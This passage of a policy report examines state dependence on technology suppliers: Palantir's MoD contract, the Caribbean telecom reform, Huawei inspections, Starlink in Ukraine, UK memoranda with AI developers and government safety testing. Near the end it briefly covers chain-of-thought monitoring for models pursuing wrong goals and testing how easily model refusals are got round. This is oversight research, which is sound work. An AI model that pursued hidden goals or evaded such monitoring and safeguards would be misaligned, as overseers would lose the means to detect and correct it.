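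The ministry made the purchase on 30 December 2025, signing a three-year agreement worth £240.6 million. Pollard said in his written answer that officials negotiated it after the partnership and separately from it. Two weeks earlier, he had told the Commons that the ministry negotiated the partnership "as part of the development of the new enterprise agreement". Healey's briefing for the September meeting also mentioned the coming purchase, although Pollard said the two sides did not discuss it there.

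The two documents can be legally separate and still influence each other. A minister who has just welcomed £1.5 billion from one company would find it awkward to give the work to its competitor three months later. Competitors could also tell from the announcement which company the ministry preferred, before any notice of the purchase appeared.

The Ministry of Defence awarded the contract without letting competitors bid. Its notice *UK5* (2025), published 13 days before the signing, relies on two exceptions in the Procurement Act 2023 that closely match the EU exceptions for sole suppliers and incompatible replacements. The ministry said that its systems used Palantir's architecture, which only Palantir could license and fully support. It said a new supplier would have to rebuild that architecture and get security approval for it again, and the ministry would have to retrain its staff during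 military operations.

These switching costs were the legal ground for excluding rivals. The ministry may well have been right about them, since its staff use the software daily and Pollard said it supports operations. But £240.6 million is more than three times the price of the previous agreement, and by not holding a competition the ministry gave up the best way to find out whether another supplier could have made switching worthwhile. In the Lords, the Conservative peer Baroness Goldie claimed that British firms had been interested in bidding, according to UK Defence Journal's *Baroness warns of unpleasant smell over Palantir contract*. The MP Martin Wrigley accused Palantir of raising its price because the ministry was locked in. He may be right, but the notices don't include the number of users or a unit price, so greater use could explain some or all of the increase.

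### What the ministry would not or could not show

The Procurement Act requires departments to publish a contract within 90 days or state why they are withholding it. The Ministry of Defence's notice of the signed contract, *MOD Palantir Enterprise Agreement* (2026), offered a redacted copy "upon request". *MoD failed to publish £240m Palantir contract* (Amin, 2026) reported that the Act does not allow this and that the ministry was more than six months late. An official blamed an "admin error". The ministry promised to publish the contract "imminently", but it was still not online on 12 November, and MPs had spent most of a year arguing about it without being able to read it. The delay may be due to carelessness rather than secrecy about this contract in particular, because Transparency International found that three in ten contracts signed under the Act remain unpublished.

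It is also hard to check whether Peter Mandelson, the ambassador to Washington until September 2025, influenced the award. He had a stake in Global Counsel, a consultancy that had Palantir as a client, and he attended a meeting between the prime minister and Palantir in February 2025. Pollard told the Commons that Mandelson had no influence on the award and that Healey alone made the decision. An MP later said, in Hansard's *Point of Order* (2026), that the Cabinet Office had confirmed no minutes of the meeting existed.

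Amin and Geoghegan (2026), in *Revealed*, used freedom of information requests to show that Palantir also led a closed review of how the ministry buys software, at about the time the company won the £240.6 million award. The review urged officials to relax scrutiny of new deals and expand existing contracts without fresh competition, and the ministry rejected only one of its 35 recommendations outright. Ministries are right to consult suppliers, who know where procurement is slow, but it is much harder to defend having one supplier lead the work in private, especially one that gains from easier extensions.

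The ministry's main defence is that it controls the data. Pollard told MPs that defence data stays in the United Kingdom and that Palantir can't change the system without the ministry's consent. Those terms address a real danger, that a foreign company could extract data or alter software that commanders rely on. But when two MPs asked for the exit strategy, Pollard talked about data sovereignty and keeping contracts under review, and described no plan for moving to another supplier. Controlling the data doesn't help the ministry switch suppliers if it still needs Palantir's software to use that data.

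### The Swiss army's assessment

During the same debate, the MP Clive Lewis said that the Swiss army had rejected Palantir on national security grounds. His claim came from an internal evaluation by the army's staff, which the Swiss magazine Republik reported in December 2025. The evaluation advised the army to consider alternatives, which is weaker than a formal ban.

According to Republik, the Swiss officers could not rule out that the American government or its intelligence services would gain access to data in the system. They also worried that the army would depend on Palantir's specialists to keep the software running, and that those specialists might not be available in a crisis. The concern about American access resembles the one about American cloud providers, though it would be weaker for software running on an army's own isolated servers. The dependence on specialists would remain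 even on such servers, because the army would still need people who understood the code.

Palantir disputed the magazine's account and went to court in Zurich to have its reply published. It says customers control their own data and decide who can see it. This addresses the concern about access better than the concern about specialists.

Switzerland and Britain also made their choices in different circumstances. Switzerland is outside NATO, so its army gains less from sharing systems with American and allied forces. The British ministry gave such sharing as a reason for staying with Palantir. The Swiss army also had no Palantir system to rebuild and no users to retrain, so it lost little by turning the company down, apart from whatever benefits the software might have brought.

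## Telephone monopolies, Huawei and Starlink

Unlike Palantir in Switzerland, the foreign suppliers in three telecoms cases were already in place. Five Caribbean states bargained together to end a British company's telephone monopoly. Britain inspected Huawei's equipment for a decade and then ordered phone companies to remove it from their 5G networks. Ukraine fights with the help of Starlink, an American satellite network that it does not control.

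### Five small states and one telephone company

Cable & Wireless, a British company, ran telephones in the Eastern Caribbean for more than a century. Under its usual licence terms, according to a report for the Caribbean Community (CARICOM), the company had the sole right to provide almost every service, paid the government a small royalty and paid nothing for radio frequencies. The government had little control over prices and learned little about the business, even where it owned shares in the company.

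St Lucia's telephone licences were due to end by March 2001, but its neighbours had longer to wait. The Royal Gazette's *Disconnected C&W plays hardball in St. Lucia* (2001) gave end dates of 2004 for St Vincent and the Grenadines, 2013 for Grenada, 2015 for St Kitts and Nevis and 2020 for Dominica. (The CARICOM report has 2006 for Grenada.)

In October 1998 St Lucia's prime minister, Kenny Anthony, proposed that the states end the monopoly together. Anthony recalled in ECTEL's *10th Anniversary Magazine* (2010) that their governments had almost no telecoms experts because they had relied on Cable & Wireless for expertise too. They borrowed US$6 million from the World Bank and added about US$4 million of their own to pay for reform. On 4 May 2000 the five signed the *Treaty Establishing the Eastern Caribbean Telecommunications Authority* (2000), which created a joint regulator, ECTEL. Antigua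 and Barbuda chose to proceed separately, and Montserrat and the British Virgin Islands could not join because they were British territories, according to *Governments Take First Step Toward Liberalising Telecom Sectors* (Richards, 2000).

The states kept more sovereignty than the term "joint regulator" suggests. *The Eastern Caribbean Telecommunications Regulatory Authority*, a paper the states presented to the ITU, the UN's telecoms agency, describes how licensing works. A company that wants to run a mobile network applies to the country where it will operate, and ECTEL reviews the application. The country can't grant a licence without ECTEL's recommendation, but it can refuse one that ECTEL recommends. The five states also passed much the same telecoms law, so a new company could plan for a market of half a million people.

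### The threat to leave St Lucia

Talks with Cable & Wireless broke down on 31 January 2001, and the company gave notice that it would leave St Lucia when its licences expired two months later. It wanted to raise domestic prices to make up for the income it expected to lose on international calls. It also wanted rules that the governments could not change for two or three years without its consent.

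No other company could have taken over St Lucia's telephones from Cable & Wireless overnight. The Royal Gazette reported that a licence clause might force the government to buy the company's assets if a court found that the government had prevented it from earning a fair return. Cable & Wireless claimed to have invested 373 million Eastern Caribbean dollars (about US$138 million) in St Lucia over ten years.

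Anthony (2001), in *Address to the Nation on Cable and Wireless*, argued that the company had chosen to make an example of St Lucia. Its licences there were about to expire, so it had no legal case to bring, and a hard line might frighten the other four countries. By Anthony's figures, the company would have given up about EC$40 million a year in after-tax profit to defend licences elsewhere that had years left to run.

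The five leaders replied on 15 February that if the company left St Lucia, the question of withdrawal would "also arise in all member states" of ECTEL, according to the Government of Saint Lucia's *OECS Heads Stand Firm on Negotiations with Cable & Wireless* (2001). Anthony later summed up the message as "Touch one, touch all." If the company earned about as much per resident in the other four states as in St Lucia, it would have lost around EC$130 million a year by leaving all five, along with the licences it was defending.

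The joint statement made the company's outside option worse, and St Lucia was also improving its own. Anthony told the public that the existing agreements guaranteed that the network would transfer to the state, which would pass it to a new company with an experienced foreign investor. He said staff would keep their jobs.

This was a gamble, since Cable & Wireless was selling businesses around the world and the British financial press expected it to sell the Caribbean ones too. If the company had really wanted to leave, the five states would all have had to replace their telephone company at the same time. The company's side had also objected, in RCR Wireless, that its licences were with individual governments and that it should negotiate with each government separately.

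Within about five weeks the company withdrew its threat and agreed to phase out its monopoly over roughly 18 months (Gregson, 2001, *Caribbean nations to phase out monopolies*). St Lucia issued it new, non-exclusive licences in October, and the five prime ministers signed a final agreement in May 2002. The company later wrote in ECTEL's magazine that it had given up the remaining years of its monopoly without seeking compensation.

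The company faced other pressures besides joint action. Jamaica had already negotiated an early end to its monopoly. In Dominica, a local firm, Marpin, persuaded two courts that the company's exclusive licence violated Marpin's right to free expression. The Privy Council in London, the final court of appeal, told the lower courts to reconsider but did not rule out Marpin's argument, leaving every exclusive licence in the region in doubt. The case helps to explain why the company accepted competition at all, but the joint statement better explains why it backed down so quickly over St Lucia.

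### What happened to prices

Even after the monopoly legally ended, a competitor's customers could not call anyone on the old network until Cable & Wireless connected its network to the competitor's. Digicel, an Irish-owned mobile company, accused Cable & Wireless of stalling, according to the Irish Examiner's *Digicel in battle royal with Cable and Wireless in St Lucia*. Anthony had to mediate, once until four in the morning.

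Digicel and AT&T both opened in 2003. According to ITU's *St. Lucia Case Study*, St Lucia had 9 mobile subscriptions per 100 people in December 2002 and 83 six months after competition began. That ninefold rise in under a year was far too large to be explained by either the spread of mobile phones everywhere at the time or the second subscriptions some people took out because calls within one network were cheaper.

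Prices fell quickly at first. In St Vincent and the Grenadines, the price of a one-minute mobile call dropped from EC$1.10 to between 72 and 79 cents at the three companies. Digicel then bought AT&T's business. By 2010 the two remaining companies charged 86 and 98 cents, although the fee they paid to connect to each other's networks had halved. The national regulator, writing in ECTEL's magazine, called this a market failing to regulate itself. Fixed-line customers did better because the states capped prices. In Dominica, the price of some local calls fell from 28 cents a minute under the monopoly to at most 7 cents under the cap.

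Nearly two decades after the reform, Embert Charles, who had run ECTEL, warned in *Reflections on the telecommunications liberalisation agenda in the Caribbean* that the region was drifting towards duopolies and possibly monopolies. The five states used their combined leverage very effectively against one company's threat, but keeping prices down required a regulator with continuing powers, and the regulator had little power over mobile prices.

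### Inspecting Huawei

British phone companies started to buy heavily from Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker, in the mid-2000s. In November 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, under an agreement with the government, to look for security flaws in its own products. Huawei owned and funded the centre and employed its staff, though the staff needed the same security clearance as intelligence officers.

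In 2013 Parliament's intelligence committee objected that Huawei was more or less policing itself, so the government created an oversight board in 2014. By 2020 the board's chair was the head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, and its deputy chair was a Huawei executive. Accountants from Ernst & Young checked every year that Huawei's headquarters wasn't interfering.

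The inspectors could read Huawei's source code, the human-readable instructions from which it builds its software. But they could learn little from it about the equipment on a mast unless that equipment's software was built from the same code. The NCSC therefore wanted the centre to build the software itself and show that it matched what British networks were running, according to Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems*. Huawei was still working towards this in 2020, ten years after the centre opened.

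The board published its findings every year, so the public learned more about this arrangement than about most of the contracts described so far. The board concluded in its *2016 Annual Report* that Britain had dealt sufficiently with the risks to national security. In its *2017 Annual Report* (2018), it could give "only limited assurance" of this. The 2019 report gave no greater assurance, but it ruled out Chinese state interference as the cause of the defects, as Li and Soo reported in the South China Morning Post.

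The 2019 report gave the example of a mobile base station whose software contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four versions. When someone discovers a flaw in OpenSSL, engineers have to find and update every affected copy, and missing one can leave the base station open to attack. Although the inspectors could count the copies, only Huawei's engineers could reorganise the code.

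Huawei promised to spend $2 billion on better engineering. A year later the HCSEC Oversight Board said it had "not yet seen anything to give it confidence" that the company could complete the work, according to Converge Digest. The board's *Annual Report 2021* said Huawei had made steady progress on particular faults, such as circuit boards with an outdated component. But the centre kept finding new faults, and the board saw no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's engineering during 2020. The report is hard to dismiss as hostile because the board's members, including a Huawei executive, agreed it unanimously.

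Inspection got individual faults repaired but didn't change how Huawei wrote software. Britain could pressure Huawei mainly by threatening to stop buying its equipment, but that threat was weaker than it looked because the phone companies had already installed so much of it and had few other suppliers.

### Why Britain removed it anyway

In January 2020 ministers decided that Huawei could stay in the less sensitive parts of the 5G network, with its share capped at 35%. In May the United States tightened its export controls so that chip factories using American technology could no longer make Huawei's designs without a licence. The NCSC concluded that Huawei would have to redesign its products around unfamiliar parts and that the risk could no longer be managed with confidence. In July the government banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of the year and ordered its removal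 from 5G networks by the end of 2027. Ministers put the combined cost of the year's decisions at up to £2 billion and the delay to 5G at two to three years.

American officials and many Conservative MPs had wanted a ban long before May, and the new export controls gave ministers a technical reason to agree with them. It's hard to separate the political motive from the technical one, but the same agency had thought the risk manageable in January, and the controls were the main change in the evidence since then. Britain had learned a great deal about Huawei's products from a decade of inspections, but the American controls made much of that knowledge of little use for judging the products Huawei would make next.

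The coming ban also interfered with the inspections. According to the board's 2021 report, uncertainty over the new law led to an unspecified "contractual matter" that limited which products the NCSC could choose to examine. The board insisted that the NCSC alone should choose, but the agency was relying on a laboratory owned by the company it was inspecting.

### Starlink in Ukraine

Hours before Russian troops crossed the border in February 2022, hackers disabled thousands of modems on a satellite network that Ukraine's army used. Two days later Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked Elon Musk on Twitter for Starlink, the satellite internet service of Musk's company SpaceX. Musk said that evening that the service was on. Like the NHS's £1 trial with Palantir, this emergency arrangement grew much faster than anyone could write terms for it.

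SpaceX donated some of Ukraine's Starlink terminals, and the American and Polish governments, charities and Ukrainians themselves bought others. In September 2022 SpaceX sent the Pentagon a letter, later obtained by CNN, asking it to take over the bill, which SpaceX put at nearly $400 million for the next year. SpaceX's own figures showed that others had paid all or part of the price of about 85% of the terminals, but only about 30% of the cost of the internet service. Musk publicly dropped the request within days of CNN's report, and the Pentagon signed a contract for the service in 2023.

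Poland has since paid about $50 million a year for Ukraine's Starlink service, which has made Ukraine dependent on Polish politics as well. In August 2025 Poland's president vetoed a bill on support for Ukrainian refugees that also provided the legal basis for the Starlink payments, and parliament had to pass a replacement.

SpaceX can switch Starlink coverage on or off by area, and none of these payers controls that decision. There are three well-known accounts of SpaceX limiting Ukraine's use, some better supported than others.

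SpaceX itself confirmed one of them in February 2023, when its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had taken steps to stop Ukraine from using Starlink to control drones because it had never meant the service to be a weapon.

In 2022, Musk refused an urgent request to turn on Starlink coverage near the Crimean coast for a Ukrainian naval drone attack on the Russian fleet. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk said that he had ordered engineers to turn coverage off, but Isaacson later corrected this, saying it was already off. Musk said that agreeing to the request would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war, and that American sanctions barred service in Crimea without government approval. The drone crews would have had no coverage in either case, but a contract that only guaranteed existing service would not have helped them when the service had never been turned on.

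The most serious account is also the most disputed. In July 2025, Reuters cited three people familiar with the order in reporting that Musk had ordered Starlink shut down over parts of southern Ukraine during a counteroffensive in September 2022. According to Reuters, at least a hundred terminals lost service, and a Ukrainian official said that an attempt to surround Russian troops had failed as a result. SpaceX called the report inaccurate without saying which parts were wrong. Having several sources strengthens the account, but they were recalling a chaotic battle almost three years later.

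### Pressure from Washington

In February 2025 the United States was pressing Ukraine to sign over rights to some of its minerals. Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink if Ukraine refused. Musk said the story was false. Two weeks later he wrote that Ukraine's "entire front line would collapse if I turned it off", but added that he would never do so or use it as a bargaining chip. When Poland's foreign minister suggested finding another supplier, the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, replied that nobody had threatened to cut Ukraine off.

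Starlink stayed on, so the reported threat may have been a negotiator's bluff, or the sources may have misread a conversation. But that March, during a wider pause in military aid and intelligence, Washington did suspend Ukraine's access to another commercial service, satellite images from the American company Maxar provided through a US government programme. Access came back within days. Ukraine therefore had good reason to take a threat to Starlink seriously.

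Ukraine also had little backup for Starlink. Eutelsat, a French satellite company, told Reuters in April 2025 that it had fewer than a thousand terminals in Ukraine, compared with roughly 50,000 for Starlink. Germany was paying for the Eutelsat terminals.

SpaceX's control of Starlink has also helped Ukraine. In February 2026 the company worked with Fedorov, by then defence minister, to block terminals that Ukraine had not registered, which cut off Russian units that had been using them at the front.

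### Predictions for the AI deals

If the Caribbean episode is a good guide, a small state negotiating alone with an AI developer will get roughly what the developer already wanted to offer. States that buy together should get better prices. Protecting themselves against the developer's withdrawal will be harder, because the Caribbean states had a right to take over the telephone network, whereas a client state normally has no such right to a model. The agreements with Rwanda and Chile will show what single states can obtain.

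The Huawei centre's record suggests that government testers of AI models will get developers to fix specific faults, especially before a release, but will have much less influence over the training methods that cause those faults. Their results will also go out of date when the developer changes the model. This prediction would be wrong if a safety institute persuaded a developer to change how it trains, or to hold back a model it wanted to sell.

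The Starlink comparison gives the bleakest prediction, which is that the developer and its home state will decide who keeps access in a crisis. A client state will have little say, even if it has paid its bills, unless it has a second supplier running or a model on its own machines. The withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June 2026 is the most direct test of this prediction. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic tests whether a developer can refuse its home state, a question that Ukraine's experience leaves open.

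## The United Kingdom's memoranda with AI developers

Between February and December 2025, the British government published memoranda of understanding with five AI companies. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) handled all of them and posted the texts on the government's website. The memoranda are short and non-binding, so what the government and the companies did afterwards matters more.

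### What the five texts promise

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the first memorandum on 13 February 2025. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), they agreed to explore how AI could help people find government information and services online.

Two narrower memoranda followed in June. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and NVIDIA on AI* (2025) covers telecoms research, for which the chipmaker would lend universities its tools. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* (2025) is with a Canadian developer, the only one of the five companies not based in the United States. The memorandum suggests that Cohere might help with "informing the development of policy positions" on defence, an odd role for a company that may end up selling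 to the armed forces.

The July agreement with OpenAI is broader. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) mentions justice, defence, security and education. It also raises the possibility of OpenAI joining AI Growth Zones, areas where the government promises data centres faster planning decisions and better access to power. The longest text is DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), which came in December. DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but the party to the agreement is Google LLC of Mountain View, California.

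| Company | What the company would do | What the government would do | Data and model access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Help improve online public services; support start-ups and universities | Explore uses together; continue joint safety research | Government can draw on Anthropic's figures on how people use its models |
| Nvidia | Provide software, computing and training for telecoms research | Bring researchers together with Nvidia | Universities use Nvidia's platforms |
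| Cohere | Support two research fellowship programmes | Possibly pilot tools across departments | Fellows use Cohere's latest models |
| OpenAI | Look for uses in government; possibly join AI Growth Zones | Look for uses and sites together | Possible programme for sharing technical information |
| Google DeepMind | Possibly lend engineers; try to build a version of its Gemini model for England's curriculum | Help set up automated laboratories | Priority access for British scientists and the AI Security Institute |

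In the OpenAI memorandum, the two sides "will" collaborate and identify opportunities, but every specific activity comes after "may". Google made firmer promises. British scientists "will receive priority access" to its scientific models, and the UK AI Security Institute will get priority technical access to its frontier models. Google's agreement lasts 36 months and is the only one of the five with an end date. Google could still withdraw the access, though it would lose some goodwill with a government it hopes to sell to.

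None of the five texts gives a company access to government records about citizens. Only Google's has a clause on personal data, which bars the parties from processing it without a separate data-sharing agreement. OpenAI's proposed "technical information sharing programme" covers what models can do and how dangerous they are. Data protection law applies with or without such a clause, but including one in OpenAI's memorandum might have spared ministers some of the criticism that followed.

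The Anthropic and OpenAI memoranda end with the same wording, which describes each as "voluntary, not legally binding, and without prejudice to any binding agreements" and leaves future procurement decisions open. Cohere's and Nvidia's have much the same terms. Google's goes further, stating that taking part will neither help nor harm the company in any competition for contracts, and that neither side intends to create a conflict of interest. Yet in the same document Google agrees to explore a "Gemini for Government" offer for departments. The clause can stop an assessor from giving Google extra points for having signed, but officials will still know what they have learned about Google's products from its engineers over three years.

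### No trials in seven months

Valliance, a consultancy that helps organisations adopt AI, sent DSIT a freedom of information request about the OpenAI memorandum. It asked when people would start to benefit, what the government meant to tackle first and how many projects had got past the experimental stage, according to *UK OpenAI deal yields no trials after seven months* (Lagonsin, 2026). DSIT replied that it had "not undertaken any trials under the memorandum of understanding for OpenAI". UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (2026) reported the answer in March.

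Valliance makes money when organisations adopt AI faster, so it has a reason to complain about delay. But the admission is the department's own.

The government responded by pointing to the Ministry of Justice's agreement to use ChatGPT and to OpenAI's work with the AI Security Institute. This response doesn't contradict the answer to Valliance, which covered only DSIT's own trials under the memorandum. The Ministry of Justice is a different department and had moved from trials to buying licences. The work with the institute began before the memorandum, which calls it an "existing partnership".

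Other UK government uses of OpenAI's models also predate the OpenAI memorandum. When the company announced it, the government had already built a chatbot on OpenAI's technology to give small businesses advice from GOV.UK, its main website. It is therefore hard to identify anything the memorandum caused. It may have made officials more willing to buy from the company, but that kind of influence leaves little evidence.

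The safety work has produced more, though it also depends little on the broad memoranda. On the day DSIT published its memorandum with Google, the AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind announced a separate one on research. AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes two years of earlier collaboration, including model testing, and promises shared data and joint publications. One of the first subjects is monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for signs that it is pursuing the wrong goals. This is closer to research on how models work than the inspections at the Huawei centre were, so it has a better chance of influencing how a developer trains them.

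### The Ministry of Justice's licences

In October 2025 the justice secretary, David Lammy, appeared at an OpenAI event in London to promote his ministry's agreement to give 2,500 civil servants ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations. The agreement followed a pilot in which they used it for writing, legal work and document analysis. OpenAI's *The next chapter for UK sovereign AI* (2025) presented the agreement as building on the memorandum.

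An award notice from the Ministry of Justice (2025) very probably records the ChatGPT purchase, because the contract covers 2,500 licences, the number OpenAI announced, and started three weeks before the announcement. The notice is for a "Foundational AI Tool Licence procurement" and lists the supplier as CDW Limited, a reseller. It doesn't name OpenAI, so a citizen searching the notices for the company would probably miss it.

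The contract is public in redacted form as the Ministry of Justice's *Order Form for Competed Goods and Services*. The first year's 2,500 licences cost £844,175, or £337.67 each (about £28 a month). The ministry can expand to 10,000 licences and extend for a second year, and it put the maximum cost at £6,753,400. That is the cost of 10,000 licences for two years at £337.67 a year each, so the estimate assumes no discount for buying four times as many. At the time, American federal agencies were getting the same product for $1 per agency for a year.

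CDW won the contract in a "mini-competition" among suppliers already approved by HealthTrust Europe, a purchasing body that mainly serves hospitals. Bidding closed on 8 September, the ministry chose CDW on 25 September and the contract started on 1 October. The ministry redacted the specification, so it is unclear how much competition there was. If the specification named ChatGPT, the bidders could compete only on resale price. If it allowed any general-purpose assistant, they could have offered Google's or Anthropic's.

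An unredacted line in the ministry's implementation plan suggests that the pilot helped OpenAI: "Pilot for winning solution in place. No additional work needed". A rival assistant would have needed installing and security checks, and staff would have had to learn it. The ministry was right to try the product before buying thousands of licences, but piloting two products side by side could have kept the contest more equal.

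The exit terms are reasonable for a small contract. The ministry can't give notice in the first year, but after that it can leave on three months' notice. It left the section on key performance indicators unused, which makes it harder to judge whether the licences are worth renewing. The UK government's press release *OpenAI to expand into UK Data hosting after major growth deal* says thousands of staff will use AI to cut 240,000 days of administration. If all of that came from the 2,500 ChatGPT users, each would save 96 days, or more than a third of a working year. The figure presumably includes other tools or covers several years.

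The ministry was also the first customer for OpenAI's new option to store data in Britain. As with American cloud services, storing the data in Britain wouldn't by itself protect it from an American court order.

### Anthropic on GOV.UK

Anthropic's memorandum is the best example of one that led to a project. In January 2026 DSIT chose the company to help build and pilot an assistant for GOV.UK, starting with advice for people looking for jobs or training. The 2025 memorandum had set out nearly the same idea, and Anthropic says the project builds on it.

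Anthropic said that DSIT had "selected" it for the pilot, but its statement did not include whether other developers had a chance to compete or what the pilot costs. Anthropic and DSIT had been working on the idea together since signing the memorandum, so if there was a competition, Anthropic entered it with about a year's knowledge of what the department wanted, regardless of the memorandum's clause on procurement.

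The terms for leaving are more encouraging. Anthropic's engineers are working alongside officials so that the government can eventually run the assistant itself, according to The Decoder's *UK government taps Anthropic AI to help citizens find jobs*. That would reduce the dependence on a supplier's specialists that worried the Swiss army about Palantir. But DSIT would still need Anthropic's permission to use the underlying model, unless officials design the assistant to work with a rival's model and regularly test it with one.

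A jobseeker who gets wrong advice about training or benefits from the assistant would naturally complain to the government, since the advice appears on its website. The memorandum lists public trust as a principle but provides no route for complaints and does not divide responsibility for errors between the department and the company.

A larger contract followed in education, though with no stated link to a memorandum. In August 2026 Jisc, the non-profit that also resells AWS services, published a notice for a time-limited trial of ChatGPT Edu and other OpenAI products. Jisc's *OpenAI Sector AI Evaluation Pilot* puts the value at $7.56 million and describes the buyer as already "in advanced negotiations" with OpenAI, which sounds more like a deal with a chosen supplier than an open competition. The pilot's value is several times the first-year cost of the Ministry of Justice's licences.

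### What became of Stargate UK

OpenAI announced Stargate UK on 16 September 2025, during the week of President Trump's state visit. Its partners were Nvidia and Nscale, a British data-centre company, and the sites would include Cobalt Park in North Tyneside. In *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025), OpenAI said it would "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 chips in the first quarter of 2026, and possibly 31,000 later. Offtake here means renting computing capacity that others have built, and OpenAI promised only to consider it.

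OpenAI paused Stargate UK on 9 April 2026, nine days after that quarter ended, and blamed regulation and energy costs. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI 'pauses' Stargate UK* identified copyright law as a particular concern but suggested that wider uncertainties might be behind the decision. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) noted that OpenAI was cutting its spending plans before selling shares to the public.

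Energy costs matter, but a change in OpenAI's own finances seems a better explanation for the timing. British electricity was already expensive when the company announced the project. If 8,000 chips and their cooling drew 16 megawatts around the clock, they would use about 140 million kilowatt-hours a year. Every extra 10p per kilowatt-hour would then add £14 million to the annual bill, but the chips themselves would probably cost several hundred million pounds.

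In July the Guardian reported that OpenAI had apparently never visited Cobalt Park. Stan's *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds* (2026) says the findings raised doubts about whether the government had done proper checks or relied on press releases. According to a summary on the Chinese technology site IT之家, *英国“星际之门”项目被曝为“空头支票”，OpenAI从未实地考察核心选址* (2026), official records showed no meeting between the local authority and either OpenAI or Nscale. It also reports that £20 billion of the £30 billion in "potential" investment that ministers had advertised was hypothetical.

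Unnamed sources told the Guardian that officials had rushed Nscale and OpenAI into the project because they needed a big announcement for Trump's visit. The sources may have wanted to shift blame from the companies to the government. A future tenant might also reasonably leave site inspections to its landlord, and Nscale said its chief commercial officer had been to North Tyneside. But the lack of meetings is hard to reconcile with a plan to have thousands of chips available within months.

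OpenAI answered the Guardian by repeating its April statement, and there has been no sign of a restart since. Projects at other British sites have had trouble too. DCD's *Microsoft pulls out of delayed Nscale data center in Loughton, Essex* covers one where Microsoft was to have been the main tenant. In September, Euronews' *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s* (2026) reported a long delay in getting enough electricity. OpenAI's complaint about British conditions therefore has some support, though it doesn't explain the timing of the pause.

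The memorandum gave ministers no way to hold OpenAI to the project. A stricter text might not have done so either, because the company could have declined to sign it. Neither OpenAI nor the government had spent much at Cobalt Park, so OpenAI could leave at little cost. *OpenAI walks away from Britain's 31 billion AI bet* (2026) quotes the Labour MP Clive Lewis, who blamed ministers "willing to dress up press releases as policy". The Liberal Democrat MP Victoria Collins called the pause a wake-up call.

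### How open are the memoranda?

Critics objected to the OpenAI memorandum as soon as it appeared. Foxglove, which had gone to court over Palantir's NHS work, called it "hopelessly vague" and warned that public data would be very valuable to OpenAI for training. Gordon Fletcher of the University of Salford saw possible benefits for public services but questioned whether the work could be transparent and use minimal data from the public. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked for clarity on "the use of citizens' data", according to BTW Media. Officials denied that the agreement involved automatic data sharing, and the published text supports them.

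Kirkwood (2025), in *Despite Risks, the UK’s Justice System Will Be Powered by ChatGPT*, made a different criticism, that OpenAI had given itself an advantage over other developers for public contracts. The evidence for this is mixed. CDW had to compete for the Ministry of Justice's contract, but the pilot had already favoured OpenAI's product, and the redactions hide whether any other developer had a real chance.

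Polling suggests that many people share the critics' unease. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 UK residents in late 2024, and 83% were concerned about public bodies sharing their data with private companies to train AI systems. In a later poll of nearly 2,000 people, published in December 2025, 84% feared that the government would put its partnerships with large technology companies ahead of the public interest when regulating AI. Neither question was about the memoranda. The first survey came before all five, and its question concerned a practice that none of them authorises. The second is more relevant, because DSIT both signs partnerships with developers and leads on AI policy.

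The best argument for the memoranda is that ministers and AI companies will talk anyway, and a signed text at least lets MPs and rival companies see which areas are under discussion. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that Kyle and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed giving everyone in Britain ChatGPT Plus, at a cost of up to £2 billion. Nothing came of the idea, and the public learned of it from journalists. Departments publish lists of ministers' meetings, but the entries usually describe the subject in only a few words. The memoranda are also more open in this respect than the early cloud discounts or the Ministry of Defence's contract with Palantir.

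Because the memoranda are not exclusive, DSIT can also compare several developers' products and advice, which is an advantage over relying on one company. It signed with Anthropic, Cohere and OpenAI within about five months. However, this arrangement mostly benefits firms large enough to get a minister's attention. UKTN reported concern among supporters of home-grown AI that the government prefers large American companies.

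Publishing the texts did not show the public what happened next, however. The public learned only through separate freedom of information requests that DSIT had run no trials with OpenAI and that nobody from OpenAI or Nscale had met the local authority about Cobalt Park. The British texts have no equivalent of the monthly review committee in Chile's memorandum, but DSIT could make up for much of this by publishing a yearly list of the projects, pilots and purchases connected to each memorandum.

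## Safety testing agreements in the United States, Australia and Singapore

Testing has been the most productive part of Britain's dealings with AI developers, and it has depended little on the broad memoranda. The United States made separate agreements for testing from the start. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a small office in the Commerce Department, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The office would get access to each company's major new models before and after release, do joint research with the companies and suggest safety improvements. The Trump administration renamed the office the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and the testing continued.

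Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026. The companies will give CAISI models with reduced or no safeguards, according to Engadget's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to provide US government with early AI*.

Access to a model without its safeguards matters because a released model normally refuses to help someone build a weapon or break into a network. A refusal shows that the safeguard works on that question, but not what the model could do for someone who got round it. Testers can measure that ability with the safeguards off, then test the ordinary version to see how much effort it takes to get past the refusals. A government needs both results because weak safeguards matter much more on a model that could do serious damage.

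### Who can publish, and who can delay a release

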